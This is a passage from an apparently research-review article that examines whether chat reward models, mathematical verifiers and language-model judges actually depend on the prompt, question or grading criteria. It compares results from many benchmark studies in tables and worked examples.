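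When paraphrases are the control for a test that changes each instruction once, the fairer comparison is how often a single paraphrase flips the judgement made under the original wording. Jeung and colleagues report this rate, and also how often a video receives both a failing and a passing score across its paraphrases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older, small model, the figures were 26% and 61% when the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the goal. The second figure is higher partly because each video has about nine paraphrases, any of which can produce a contradiction.

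A model that ignores the instruction is perfectly stable under paraphrase, so stability isn't evidence of understanding. RoboReward-8B, one of the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained, flipped on only 1% to 4% of paraphrases, a lower rate than nearly all the general-purpose models tested. But when Liu and colleagues changed the object in the command, the model's gain stayed the same 50% of the time. Its coarse five-point scale makes ties more likely, and the two benchmarks use different videos, but some of its stability under paraphrase may still come from the same insensitivity that makes it miss a changed object.

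## Do chat reward models depend on the prompt?

Chat reward models have done very badly on some counterfactual-instruction tests and almost perfectly on others. The models have improved over time, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Noticing that a response was written for a different prompt is much easier than choosing between two responses that both address the prompt.

### Similar instructions with different answers

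In 2024 Shen and colleagues published a benchmark called Contrast Instructions, which consists of pairs of similar instructions, such as the questions about RAM and ROM in the previous section. Another pair asks for the three primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in the additive one (red, green and blue). The benchmark draws on four existing datasets, and the correct response to each instruction is the one that people preferred.

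They tested reward models fine-tuned from LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, on human preferences from the same datasets. The table shows how often the models and people chose the right response to an instruction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 50.1% | 81.0% |
| Translations | 56.4% | 89.0% |
| Paraphrases of tweets | 60.1% | 83.0% |
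| News summaries | 47.7% | 78.0% |
| Average | 53.6% | 82.8% |

When the models instead chose the right instruction for a response, they averaged 49.4%, while people averaged 81.7%. A single model trained on all four datasets did no better on either task.

The result for news summaries is the most surprising. In one pair, the first article is about a woman who lost her Staten Island home in a storm, and the second is about an English couple who had almost given up on having a child. Each summary opens with the names of the people in its article, so matching the names would be enough to get the pair right. The training data may explain why the model didn't learn this. It learned from ranked summaries of the same article, which would mostly contain the right names, so checking them would rarely have lowered the loss.

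These results come from one base model, which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. They show that ordinary preference training can produce a reward model that hardly connects responses to instructions, but they provide little evidence about how common this is among newer models.

### Reward gaps under random prompts

When Mao and colleagues swapped the prompts for QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong chat model that is newer than the LLaMa-7B ones, its reward gaps stayed centred near their original values. For example, if the model preferred one answer to a cooking question by two points, it would still tend to prefer that answer by about two points when the question was about tax law. The response pairs came from two datasets that the model had trained on, and the new prompts were drawn at random from the same dataset.

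This suggests that most of the model's preference didn't depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show that the preference was wrong, because there is no correct gap for a randomly swapped prompt. Individual prompts may also have raised or lowered the gap in ways the averages don't show.

A bigger limitation is that the model had already trained on these pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that reward models get some pairs right only after seeing them in training. QRM-Llama3-8B may have learned to favour particular responses in its training data, and its preferences between new responses could then depend more on the prompt.

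### Scores under wrong prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a much broader set of prompt substitutions. Their six main reward models have seven to eight billion parameters. Three of them (Tulu 3 and two Skywork models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1) were trained on choices between two responses. The other three (ArmoRM, URM and DPA) were trained on ratings of single responses. They also tested smaller and larger reward models and several general language models used as judges.

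The main test used 519 prompts from the dataset HelpSteer2, with two responses each. The experimenters rescored every response under four random prompts, under the four prompts most similar to its own, and under three related tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the average drop in score when the prompt was replaced, in standard deviations of the scores under the original prompts. The second is the percentage of responses that scored higher under their original prompt than under every substitute. Chance would give 20% with four substitutes and 25% with three.

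| Reward model | Random prompts | Most similar wording | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16, 99% | 3.09, 97% | 2.16, 97% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60, 98% | 3.38, 97% | 2.55, 97% |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09, 88% | 1.19, 90% | 1.08, 96% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65, 99% | 3.24, 97% | 1.90, 94% |
| URM | 3.25, 99% | 3.11, 98% | 2.16, 96% |
| DPA | 3.37, 94% | 2.94, 91% | 1.77, 96% |

A fall of three standard deviations would put an average response near the bottom of the pool. Paraphrasing the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so a change of wording can't explain falls this large. The prompts themselves cause part of the related-task penalty for two of the models, the Llama-based Skywork model and DPA (see the previous section), but random prompts showed no such effect.

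Model size doesn't seem to matter much. A 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model recognised the original prompt among random ones 99% of the time, and its scores fell by 2.77 standard deviations. The training objective can matter a lot. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own 0.6-billion-parameter models, those trained to predict human ratings recognised the original prompt 96% of the time. Those trained to output 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one did so only 60% of the time, though their accuracy on held-out pairs was only slightly lower (65% against 69%).

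The experimenters also tried prompts that overlap with the original. When the new prompt asked only part of the original question, scores fell by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, and the response scored higher with the original prompt 69% to 79% of the time. A smaller penalty makes sense here, since a full answer to a question usually answers its parts too. When the new prompt was a broader question that included the original, the response was incomplete, and it scored higher with the original prompt 90% to 95% of the time.

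These models look far better than the LLaMa-7B ones, which did no better than chance with a single wrong instruction. But most of the substitutions are easier to spot than those in Contrast Instructions. A related task asks for something else on the same topic, whereas swapping "RAM" for "ROM" changes one letter and calls for the same kind of answer, so a model could do very well in the table above and still confuse the two.

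Earlier turns of a conversation also affect scores. In 163 multi-turn conversations, the experimenters deleted everything before the user's last message and rescored the final response. Across the 17 models tested, the average change in score ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. These are absolute changes, so they don't show whether the scores with the full conversation were better.

### Which prompts got good answers?

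Another of their tests compared the models' scores with human judgement, using 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness. For each prompt, the experimenters averaged the model's scores for the four responses and, separately, the human ratings. Across prompts, the two averages correlated at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When the experimenters replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

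Under the fixed instruction, differences between groups of four responses still made up 47% to 79% of the variation in the six main models' scores. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, and these evidently still affected the scores. But without the prompt, the scores hardly tracked which groups people found more helpful.

The original correlations are somewhat inflated because both averages cover the same four responses. When the experimenters averaged the model's scores over two of the responses and the human ratings over the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. But human ratings of the two pairs correlated at only 0.38, so the models were not far below the limit set by noise in the ratings.

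Tracking which prompts got good answers matters for filtering data but, as the first section explained, not for best-of-N.

### A prompt for every response

Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark, published in May 2026, directly tests the choice between responses. Each of its 1,097 tasks has four responses and a prompt to suit each one. The tasks cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and their style settings must be a minimum distance apart so that no two responses are too alike.

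A language model read all four responses and then wrote the prompts, which describe a situation or need without naming the style outright. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

The benchmark covers 24 configurations: eight dedicated reward models, fourteen ways of getting a score or ranking from a general language model, and two models trained with direct preference optimisation, which Zhou and Li use to derive their scores. The median configuration was right on about 61% of pairs and 37% of choices among four, compared with 50% and 25% for a model that ignores the prompt. Some general models lower these medians because they give whole-number ratings, which often tie, and ties count as wrong. The dedicated reward models alone had medians of 64% and 41%.

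Four of those eight are also among the six main models in the prompt-substitution tests (for the Llama-based Skywork model, the versions may differ).

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random ones | Own prompt beats three related tasks | Right response of two | Right response of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 99% | 97% | 70% | 49% |
| URM | 99% | 96% | 67% | 45% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 98% | 97% | 65% | 42% |
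| Tulu 3 | 88% | 96% | 63% | 39% |
| *Chance* | 20% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The same models almost always recognise which prompt a response belongs to, but in less than half of cases they choose the response that the prompt calls for. All four responses address the task, so the models can't find the right one by ruling out off-topic responses.

Some of the prompt's effect in RMGAP also comes from its wording. The Qwen3-based Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time. This measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a change, but the result shows that a change in ranking doesn't always reflect what the user wants.

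These scores may also understate the models' ability, because some prompts could be faulty. Language models wrote the prompts, and the automatic check required a good average score across each task's four prompts, so one ambiguous prompt could pass along with three clear ones. The benchmark also tests style, and a model that often misjudges how formal an answer should be might still give a low score to an answer that names the wrong capital.

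### Do preferences survive a wrong prompt?

These findings could be reconciled if a wrong prompt lowers every score by about the same amount. Large penalties for wrong prompts would then make the right prompt easy to identify from the scores but leave the reward gaps stable, as they are in QRM-Llama3-8B.

There is some evidence that chat reward models depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split up the variation in scores and found that whether a response was paired with its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of which response it was. Both responses to a prompt benefit from that match, so most of the effect could cancel when the model compares them.

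However, if a wrong prompt lowered every score equally, a model would still prefer the same responses. The study estimated slopes that can test this. Each slope is the number of standard deviations a model's score rises when the human rating rises by one standard deviation, among responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, random prompts | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, random prompts |
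|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Under random prompts, Tulu 3 keeps about three quarters of its slope on HelpSteer2, which is close to the predicted pattern. The other five models keep between an eighth and a third. On HelpSteer, three of the six slopes turn negative, so these models tend to give higher scores to the responses that people rated lower.

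The random prompts differ between responses, which adds noise and might shrink the slopes. But the slopes were also low with a single fixed instruction, which doesn't add this noise (0.07 to 0.23 on HelpSteer2 and −0.19 to 0.21 on HelpSteer). These models therefore seem to need the prompt to rank responses as people do, unlike the mathematical verifier in the first section, which ranked solutions almost as well without the question.

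The slopes may be negative because good answers are often specific. "Lower it into boiling water and wait eight minutes" clearly doesn't answer a question about Australia, whereas a vague reply like "I'm not sure, it depends" fits almost any question. A model that penalises irrelevance would then penalise the better answer more.

So equal penalties don't explain most of these results, and the contrast with QRM-Llama3-8B remains. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't test that model, so it could be a different kind from the ones they did. The measures also differ. The slopes only capture preferences that agree with human ratings, so they could miss, for example, a preference for long answers that doesn't depend on the prompt and so persists when the prompt is wrong.

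Training data is another possible explanation. ArmoRM and DPA were both trained on HelpSteer ratings, and two of the three slopes that stay positive on HelpSteer are theirs. If models retain preferences between responses they were trained on, that would also fit the stable gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B. Tulu 3 is a counterexample because its slope stays positive without HelpSteer training. Repeating the gap test with QRM-Llama3-8B on new responses would help test this explanation.

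None of this shows what happens when the responses do address the new prompt. RMGAP can help test that because it has a prompt for each response. Two responses and their prompts give two comparisons, one under each prompt. If a model gets both right, it has reversed its ranking correctly. If it gets only one right, it scores the same response higher both times, and if it gets neither right, it has reversed its ranking the wrong way.

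An accuracy of 70% means that correct reversals outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points, twice the distance from 50%. Ignoring ties, the best model on pairs therefore reversed its preference correctly in 40% to 70% of cases. If wrong reversals were rare, it preferred the same response under both prompts more than half the time. For the median dedicated reward model, correct reversals outnumbered wrong ones by only about 29 points.

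## Do verifiers of mathematical reasoning use the question?

The chat reward models in the previous section mostly needed the right prompt to rank responses as people do. The mathematical verifier in the first section seemed different, because it chose solutions almost as well without the question. Xu and colleagues, who reported that result in February 2025, concluded that verifiers mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people overstate the role of understanding the problem. Their experiments show that the verifiers could often work without the question, but not that they ignored it, and some of the results suggest that they used it.

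### Deleting and shuffling the question

The study covered four verifiers: two process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome model and a process model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from five datasets, from the school-level word problems of GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench. The experimenters deleted the question, shuffled the questions to pair solutions with the wrong questions, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. They also removed parts of the solution.

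The table shows the percentage of problems solved with best-of-N, averaged over four of the datasets. For the Skywork verifiers, N is 16 and a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote the solutions. For the Llama verifiers, N is 8 and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model wrote them.

| Verifier | Policy alone | Full input | No question | Shuffled questions | First half of solution removed | Second half removed |
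|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama process model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

We can't learn much from the Skywork results, because these verifiers improved accuracy so little even with the question. The policy alone solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the smaller verifier raised the overall average by only 2.1 points. Even if deleting the question had made that verifier's choices random, the average would have dropped by only about two points.

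Differences this small are also noisy. The 7B verifier's loss from deletion was 0.2 points, but its score fell by 2.0 points on MATH500 and rose by 2.6 on Minerva Math. Minerva Math has 272 problems, so that rise is seven more correct answers. For the 1.5B verifier, the loss from deletion was 0.9 points with 4 candidates, 0.2 with 8 and 0.4 with 16.

The Llama verifiers produced larger gains. The outcome model added 10.4 points to the policy's accuracy, and deleting the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, or 29%. The process model added 8.2 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by 1.9 points, or 23%. Both models kept most of their gain without the question, but the question clearly helped.

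For the outcome model, deleting the question did as much damage as deleting the first half of the solution, and slightly more than deleting the second half. This doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' claim that the question matters less than the reasoning steps. They base that claim partly on score changes in the 1.5B Skywork verifier. Deleting the question generally changed its scores least, and removing the working to leave only the final answer changed them most. But scores can change a lot without changing which solution ranks first.

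Shuffling the questions eliminated the Llama verifiers' gain. With the wrong questions, the outcome model chose correctly 24.0% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. A verifier that ignored the question would have scored every solution as before, so its accuracy would have stayed at 35.2%. The Llama verifiers therefore did use the question when they had one, even though they performed fairly well without one.

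### What would a perfect verifier do?

A perfect verifier would also lose all of its gain when the questions were shuffled. If the question is about the length of a rope, eight solutions about the distance someone walks to work are all wrong, so it doesn't matter which one the verifier ranks first.

A perfect verifier could still do quite well without the question, because it could work out roughly what problem each solution was trying to solve and reject solutions with mistakes. We should therefore expect a good verifier to lose roughly a little of its performance when questions are deleted and all of it when they are shuffled. But a mediocre verifier that checked the working and noticed when the question was about something else would produce the same pattern.

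The smaller Skywork verifier kept 1.0 of its 2.1 points when the questions were shuffled, while the larger one kept only 0.3 of 3.0. Perhaps the smaller one relies more on the solution alone, but a difference this small could easily be noise.

Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all the candidate solutions to a problem received the same wrong question. If they received different ones, a verifier that gave higher scores with easier questions would have ranked the candidates partly by the difficulty of their questions. That could destroy the gain even if the verifier never compared the solution with the question. The verifier would still be using the question, but only in the weak sense that its score changes with it.

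### Do scores fall when the question is wrong?

Shuffling the questions in a dataset leaves their average difficulty the same, so if average scores fall, it is probably because the solutions no longer fit the questions. Xu and colleagues reported only the size of the score changes, but *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also reported their direction. It tested the 7B Skywork verifier and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, another process reward model. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

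| Change | Qwen | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Both verifiers gave lower scores on average with an unrelated question. However, the paper's discussion of this test contradicts these averages. It describes Skywork's score changes as clustering around −0.8 and Qwen's as mostly near zero, which would make Skywork much better at detecting the mismatch. At least one account must be wrong, so we can't tell from this test how well either verifier detects an unrelated question.

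The paper is more consistent about changing the numbers in the question, which lowered both verifiers' scores a lot. In one example, Jeff works 3 miles from home in the original question and walks there and back 5 times a week. The altered question changes these numbers to 8 miles and 7 times, but the solution still begins with Jeff walking 3 miles.

This does more damage than a question about something else entirely, possibly because the first step now directly contradicts the question, whereas a question about ropes doesn't contradict any particular statement about Jeff. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score of any step as Qwen's score for the whole solution, so one obvious contradiction would be enough to give the solution a low score. Xu and colleagues also found that changing the numbers moved scores more than shuffling did, especially on GSM8K.

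These results strongly suggest that the verifiers do not ignore the question. But a verifier could notice that 3 has become 8 just by comparing numbers, without working out what the question asks.

### Why deleting the question often does little harm

A worked solution often repeats enough of the question to expose a mistake. For example, "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, so he walks 6 miles per day" states both the distance and the return trip.

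*What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* found something similar in 2024 by training step-level reward models on mathematical expressions alone. These models predicted preferences and guided the search for solutions about as well as models that received the full text. Because they were trained on the reduced input, their results avoid a problem with removing the question only at test time, which is that the model may find the input unfamiliar.

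*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a method that does roughly the opposite of deleting the instruction. The method gives a language model only the response, asks it to guess the instruction, and scores the response by the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. Across 13 small models, it chose the right response out of four 59.6% of the time on a test of whether responses stay on topic, but only 27.2% of the time on mathematics, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

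Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem probably lead to very similar guesses, so checking whether a guess matches the question hardly helps to tell the solutions apart. This fits the deletion results, since it suggests that most wrong solutions address the right problem but make a mistake in the working. Word overlap is also a crude measure, and larger models might make more precise guesses.

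A verifier that always uses the question can therefore lose little accuracy on average when the question is deleted. Suppose that in 3 out of 100 problems, one of the candidates is a sound solution to the wrong question, and that every other mistake is visible in the working. Deleting the question could then lower the verifier's accuracy by at most three percentage points. A test on ordinary candidates would mostly measure how rare such solutions are.

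### A sound solution to a different question

Consider two invented questions:

- x1: A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?
- x2: A jacket costs $80 before a 20% discount. What did it cost after?

And two solutions:

- y1: 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The answer is $100.
- y2: 20% of 80 is 16, and 80 − 16 = 64. The answer is $64.

The first solution is correct for x1 and the second for x2. If y2 is paired with x1, its calculations are all still right, and the numbers 80 and 20 still match the question. Its mistake is taking 20% off a price that already includes the discount.

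Now compare a verifier that understands the question with one that only checks the calculations and whether the numbers match.

| Test | Understands the question | Only checks calculations and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the question, with ordinary candidates | Small loss | Small loss |
| Use an unrelated question | Scores fall | Scores fall |
| Change $80 to $50 in the question | Scores fall | Scores fall |
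| Choose between y1 and y2 under each question | Right both times | Same choice both times, so right once |
| Delete the question, then choose between y1 and y2 | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% | Accuracy stays at 50% |

The first three tests, which are essentially the ones both studies ran, can't distinguish the two verifiers. The last two tests can, because they use solutions that are each correct for one of the questions. Guessing the instruction wouldn't help here, because the two questions contain the same words in a different order. Even if the method recovered x2 perfectly from y2, the word overlap with x1 would be complete.

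A known correct answer makes the problem much easier. Many developers train models on mathematics using verifiers that compare the model's final answer with a reference answer, and such a verifier would reject $64 for x1. The reference answer largely replaces the question. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) even left out the question when they used general language models for this comparison, to stop the models from overthinking. They included it for verifiers trained for the task but didn't measure its effect. This approach only works for problems with a known final answer, which excludes most proofs.

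Another option is to ask for two separate judgements. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a benchmark of worked solutions to equations, requires one judgement on whether the final answer satisfies the original equation and another on whether all the working is valid. For y2 under x1, the equivalent judgements would be "no" and "yes", a difference that a single score would hide. However, the benchmark mainly changes the steps of a solution, for example by adding the same term to both sides, and these changes leave the original equation as it was.

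### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The verifiers in these deletion and shuffling tests produce a score directly. Many newer ones first write an analysis, which should give them a better chance of detecting the mistake in the jacket problem. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a verifier on written checks of partial solutions, averaging about 1,000 tokens each. The verifier in *R-PRM* (2025) examines, among other things, the purpose of each step and the source of its data. Tracing the 80 in y2 to its source would lead to the question, which gives 80 as the price after the discount.

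A verifier can also solve the problem itself before looking for mistakes, a strategy that *Variation in Verification* (2025) included among its prompts. For x1, it would get $100 and so have a good reason to reject $64. Such a verifier should depend more on the question, because it has to know the problem to solve it. But it might still reconstruct the problem from the solution, which could be enough to judge ordinary candidates.

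No published test appears to delete or change the question given to a mathematical verifier that reasons before scoring. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's recent experiments with wrong prompts used general chat and instruction-following data. The results from 2025 and early 2026 therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that these newer verifiers use the question or that they ignore it.

Recent tests of mathematical verifiers mostly change the solution, not the question. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added redundant steps, reordered steps and inserted phrases such as "clearly", without changing the final answer. Redundant steps raised the Qwen verifier's score by more than 10% for almost half of the solutions. This shows that the score depends on irrelevant features of the solution, but not whether it depends on the question, which stayed the same throughout. *The Hidden Bias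 of Process Reward Models* (2026) included a reasoning verifier in its comparisons, but used benchmarks that test for mistakes in the steps.

The same is true of harder problems. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, mostly in modes that reason before answering, on proofs with deliberately inserted errors. No model agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The models were given the problem even in the "blind" condition, which withheld the reference solution and marking scheme.

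The exact wording of a problem mattered in a few cases. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a geometry problem that someone had reworded incorrectly. The solution pointed out the mistake and addressed the intended problem, but the verifier rejected it because recovering that problem required an extra assumption. That verifier may have held the solution too strictly to the question as written. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which a grader built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had differed substantially from experts. One solution incorrectly rewrote a key condition and then reasoned from the altered version, much as y2 does with the price of the jacket.

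## Do language-model judges apply the criteria they are given?

A mathematical verifier normally receives only the question as its instruction, but a judge receives both the user's task and the criteria for grading the answers, and it can fail to use either one.

Suppose the user asks "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and the grading criterion is "Prefer the answer in plainer language."

| | Answer | Answers the question? | Language |
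|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaves hold a green substance that hides a yellow one. In autumn the green breaks down and the yellow shows. | yes | plain |
| B | As autumn's chill descends, chlorophyll yields the stage to carotenoids, whose golden splendour was there all along. | yes | ornate |
| C | Trees drop their leaves to save water. | no | very plain |

The judge should prefer answer A to both B and C. If it prefers B to A, it has neglected the criterion, perhaps because B is more polished. If it prefers C to A, it has applied the criterion but neglected the task.

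Early tests checked whether judges ignored the task. LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, pairs a response that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't. In its harder pairs, the response that fails to follow the instruction looks better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who tested some judges as well as reward models, also changed the task by substituting prompts.

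*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ran five open-weight judges on LLMBar with three versions of the grading criteria. The versions differ in how severely the judge should treat errors and whether it should check the facts before choosing. All three ask for the response that best does what the user asked, so the right choice should rarely change. Testing whether a judge applies a criterion requires criteria that change which response should win.

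### When the criterion conflicts with the judge's preference

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons between text, image, video and audio responses. Three PhD students wrote the criteria and labelled which response met each one better. In one example, two responses describe a video about caring for roses. One mentions more of the products shown, but the criterion asks for a coherent chronological account, and the annotators preferred the other response. GPT-4o also chose the response with the clearer sequence, though its explanation mentioned the other's extra detail.

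Jin and colleagues tested how well judges apply a criterion that conflicts with their own preferences. They first recorded each judge's preferences without any criterion, then measured its accuracy with the criterion. When a judge's initial preference conflicted with the correct choice under the criterion, its accuracy was lower than when the two agreed, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

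The paper doesn't specify whether these drops are relative or in percentage points. If GPT-4o-mini were 85% accurate in the agreeing group, its accuracy in the conflicting group would be about 59% with a percentage-point drop and 63% with a relative drop. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the drop may be different for current judges.

A judge that ignored the criterion completely would be right in every agreeing comparison and wrong in every conflicting one. Both models' accuracy dropped by much less than that, which shows that they often changed their preference to fit the criterion.

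The drops may also overstate how much the models neglected the criteria. The conflicting group contains every comparison in which the judge's original preference was wrong, and some of these comparisons are hard. For example, a judge that fails to detect a ball in a video could choose wrongly both with and without the criterion that the ball should be visible.

Using two criteria that favour different responses would avoid this problem, because the experimenter wouldn't need to sort the comparisons by the judge's own mistakes. The benchmark could support such a test, since it averages 2.7 criteria per pair of text responses.

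### Removing the criteria

Removing the criteria shows how much they affect a judge's agreement with people. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 scored 100 coding samples with a rubric (a written set of grading criteria) and again with only a request for an overall score. The paper compared their scores with human ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The judges' alphas were between 0.30 and 0.51 without the rubric and between 0.86 and 0.92 with it.

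That is a large improvement, but the human raters also used the rubric in the second condition. Some of the increase could therefore come from people rating the code more consistently. Comparing both sets of judge scores with the same human ratings would separate the two effects.

In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate news summaries and short stories with its reasoning turned off. The model gave either one rating for overall quality or separate ratings on the criteria that people had used, and the researchers averaged the separate ratings. Its correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.693 without the criteria to 0.721 with them for summaries, and from 0.462 to 0.587 for stories. The criteria probably helped, especially for stories, but averaging several ratings also reduces noise, which could raise the correlation even if the criteria had no effect.

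Adding criteria can also make a judge less accurate. Yamamoto and Kuroki tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a set of score levels, on four other benchmarks. They had it rate responses on 28 general criteria and trained a predictor to combine the ratings. The predictor did worse than Jev's single overall rating on all four. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, accuracy was 70.7% with the criteria and 78.9% without them. A judge could apply every criterion faithfully and still get this result if the criteria left out what made the responses correct.

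*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) provides stronger evidence that criteria affect scores. It compared several influences on a judge's strictness and found that the rubric's content mattered more than the choice of judge model. But a stricter rubric could lower every score without changing which output ranks first, so the result mainly supports the weak claim from the first section, that scores change with the instruction.

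Clearer criteria don't necessarily bring a judge closer to people's judgements. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people. The judges may have converged on a reading of the criteria that people didn't share.

### Reversing the criteria

A more demanding test reverses a criterion and checks whether the verdict reverses too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations, used a language model to reverse the criteria, and checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked each response pass or fail under both the original and the reversed criterion.

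When the criterion was reversed, the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for responses written by Llama. The ideal rate is 100%, as Bagaria and colleagues assume, only if the reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original. If the original is "recommends seeing a doctor" and the reversed version is "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both, so its verdict should stay the same. If the reversed version were "does not recommend seeing a doctor", every response would pass exactly one of the two.

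Another of their experiments suggests the judge's problems went beyond neglecting the criteria. They kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. It may have been poor at the whole task, or many of the generated responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. Either way, its failure to respond to reversed criteria can't be attributed to neglect of the criteria alone. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the judges developers use now.

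Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion without the response, and these did better than chance. That isn't good evidence of a faulty judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could also predict a perfect judge's verdicts to some extent. For example, if few responses give the correct dose of a drug, "fail" is a good guess whenever the criterion asks for it.

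### Reversing only the numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges, including newer ones, with a different kind of reversal. They kept the criteria but reversed the scale's numbering, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor" or its equivalent. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. After conversion, a judge that followed the descriptions perfectly would have the same scores as before the reversal.

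Judges don't always give the same score twice, even with identical instructions, so the experimenters also repeated the original test unchanged. The table shows how often the scores matched exactly on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries.

| Judge | Same instructions repeated | Numbering reversed | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
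| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |

Most of Gemma's disagreements under the reversed scale are due to the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's are no more than its ordinary inconsistency. Without the repeated run, the two would look almost equally sensitive to the numbering. Across the seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbers lowered agreement more than repeating the run did in 34 of 35 combinations.

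The judges still followed the descriptions most of the time. If a judge had ignored them and kept giving the same number, only scores of 3 would have matched after conversion. The reversal affected rankings less than individual scores. On BiGGen-Bench, another of the benchmarks, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically under both numberings, but GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a correlation of only 0.286.

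Like the paraphrase tests for robot reward models, this test measures the effect of an irrelevant feature of the instruction. A judge could get a perfect score on it without applying the criteria, for example by always rating the most polished answer highest.

### Changing how much a criterion matters

PRISM changes the emphasis on a criterion instead of deleting or reversing it. Yamamoto and Kuroki had a judge score the same output normally, then with an instruction to weigh one quality more heavily, and then with one to weigh it less heavily. They developed the method to correct judges' scores using human labels, but the changes in score also show how a judge responds to its criteria.

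In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol rated a one-sentence summary of an article about the football club Barcelona. It gave the summary 6 out of 10 normally, 5 when coverage of the article's important content counted for more, and 7 when coverage counted for less, which makes sense if the summary was weak on coverage. But the score rose to 7 both when fluency counted for more and when fluency counted for less. If the overall score is a weighted average that includes fluency, raising and lowering fluency's weight shouldn't both increase the score. However, a one-point change in a single rating could easily be noise.

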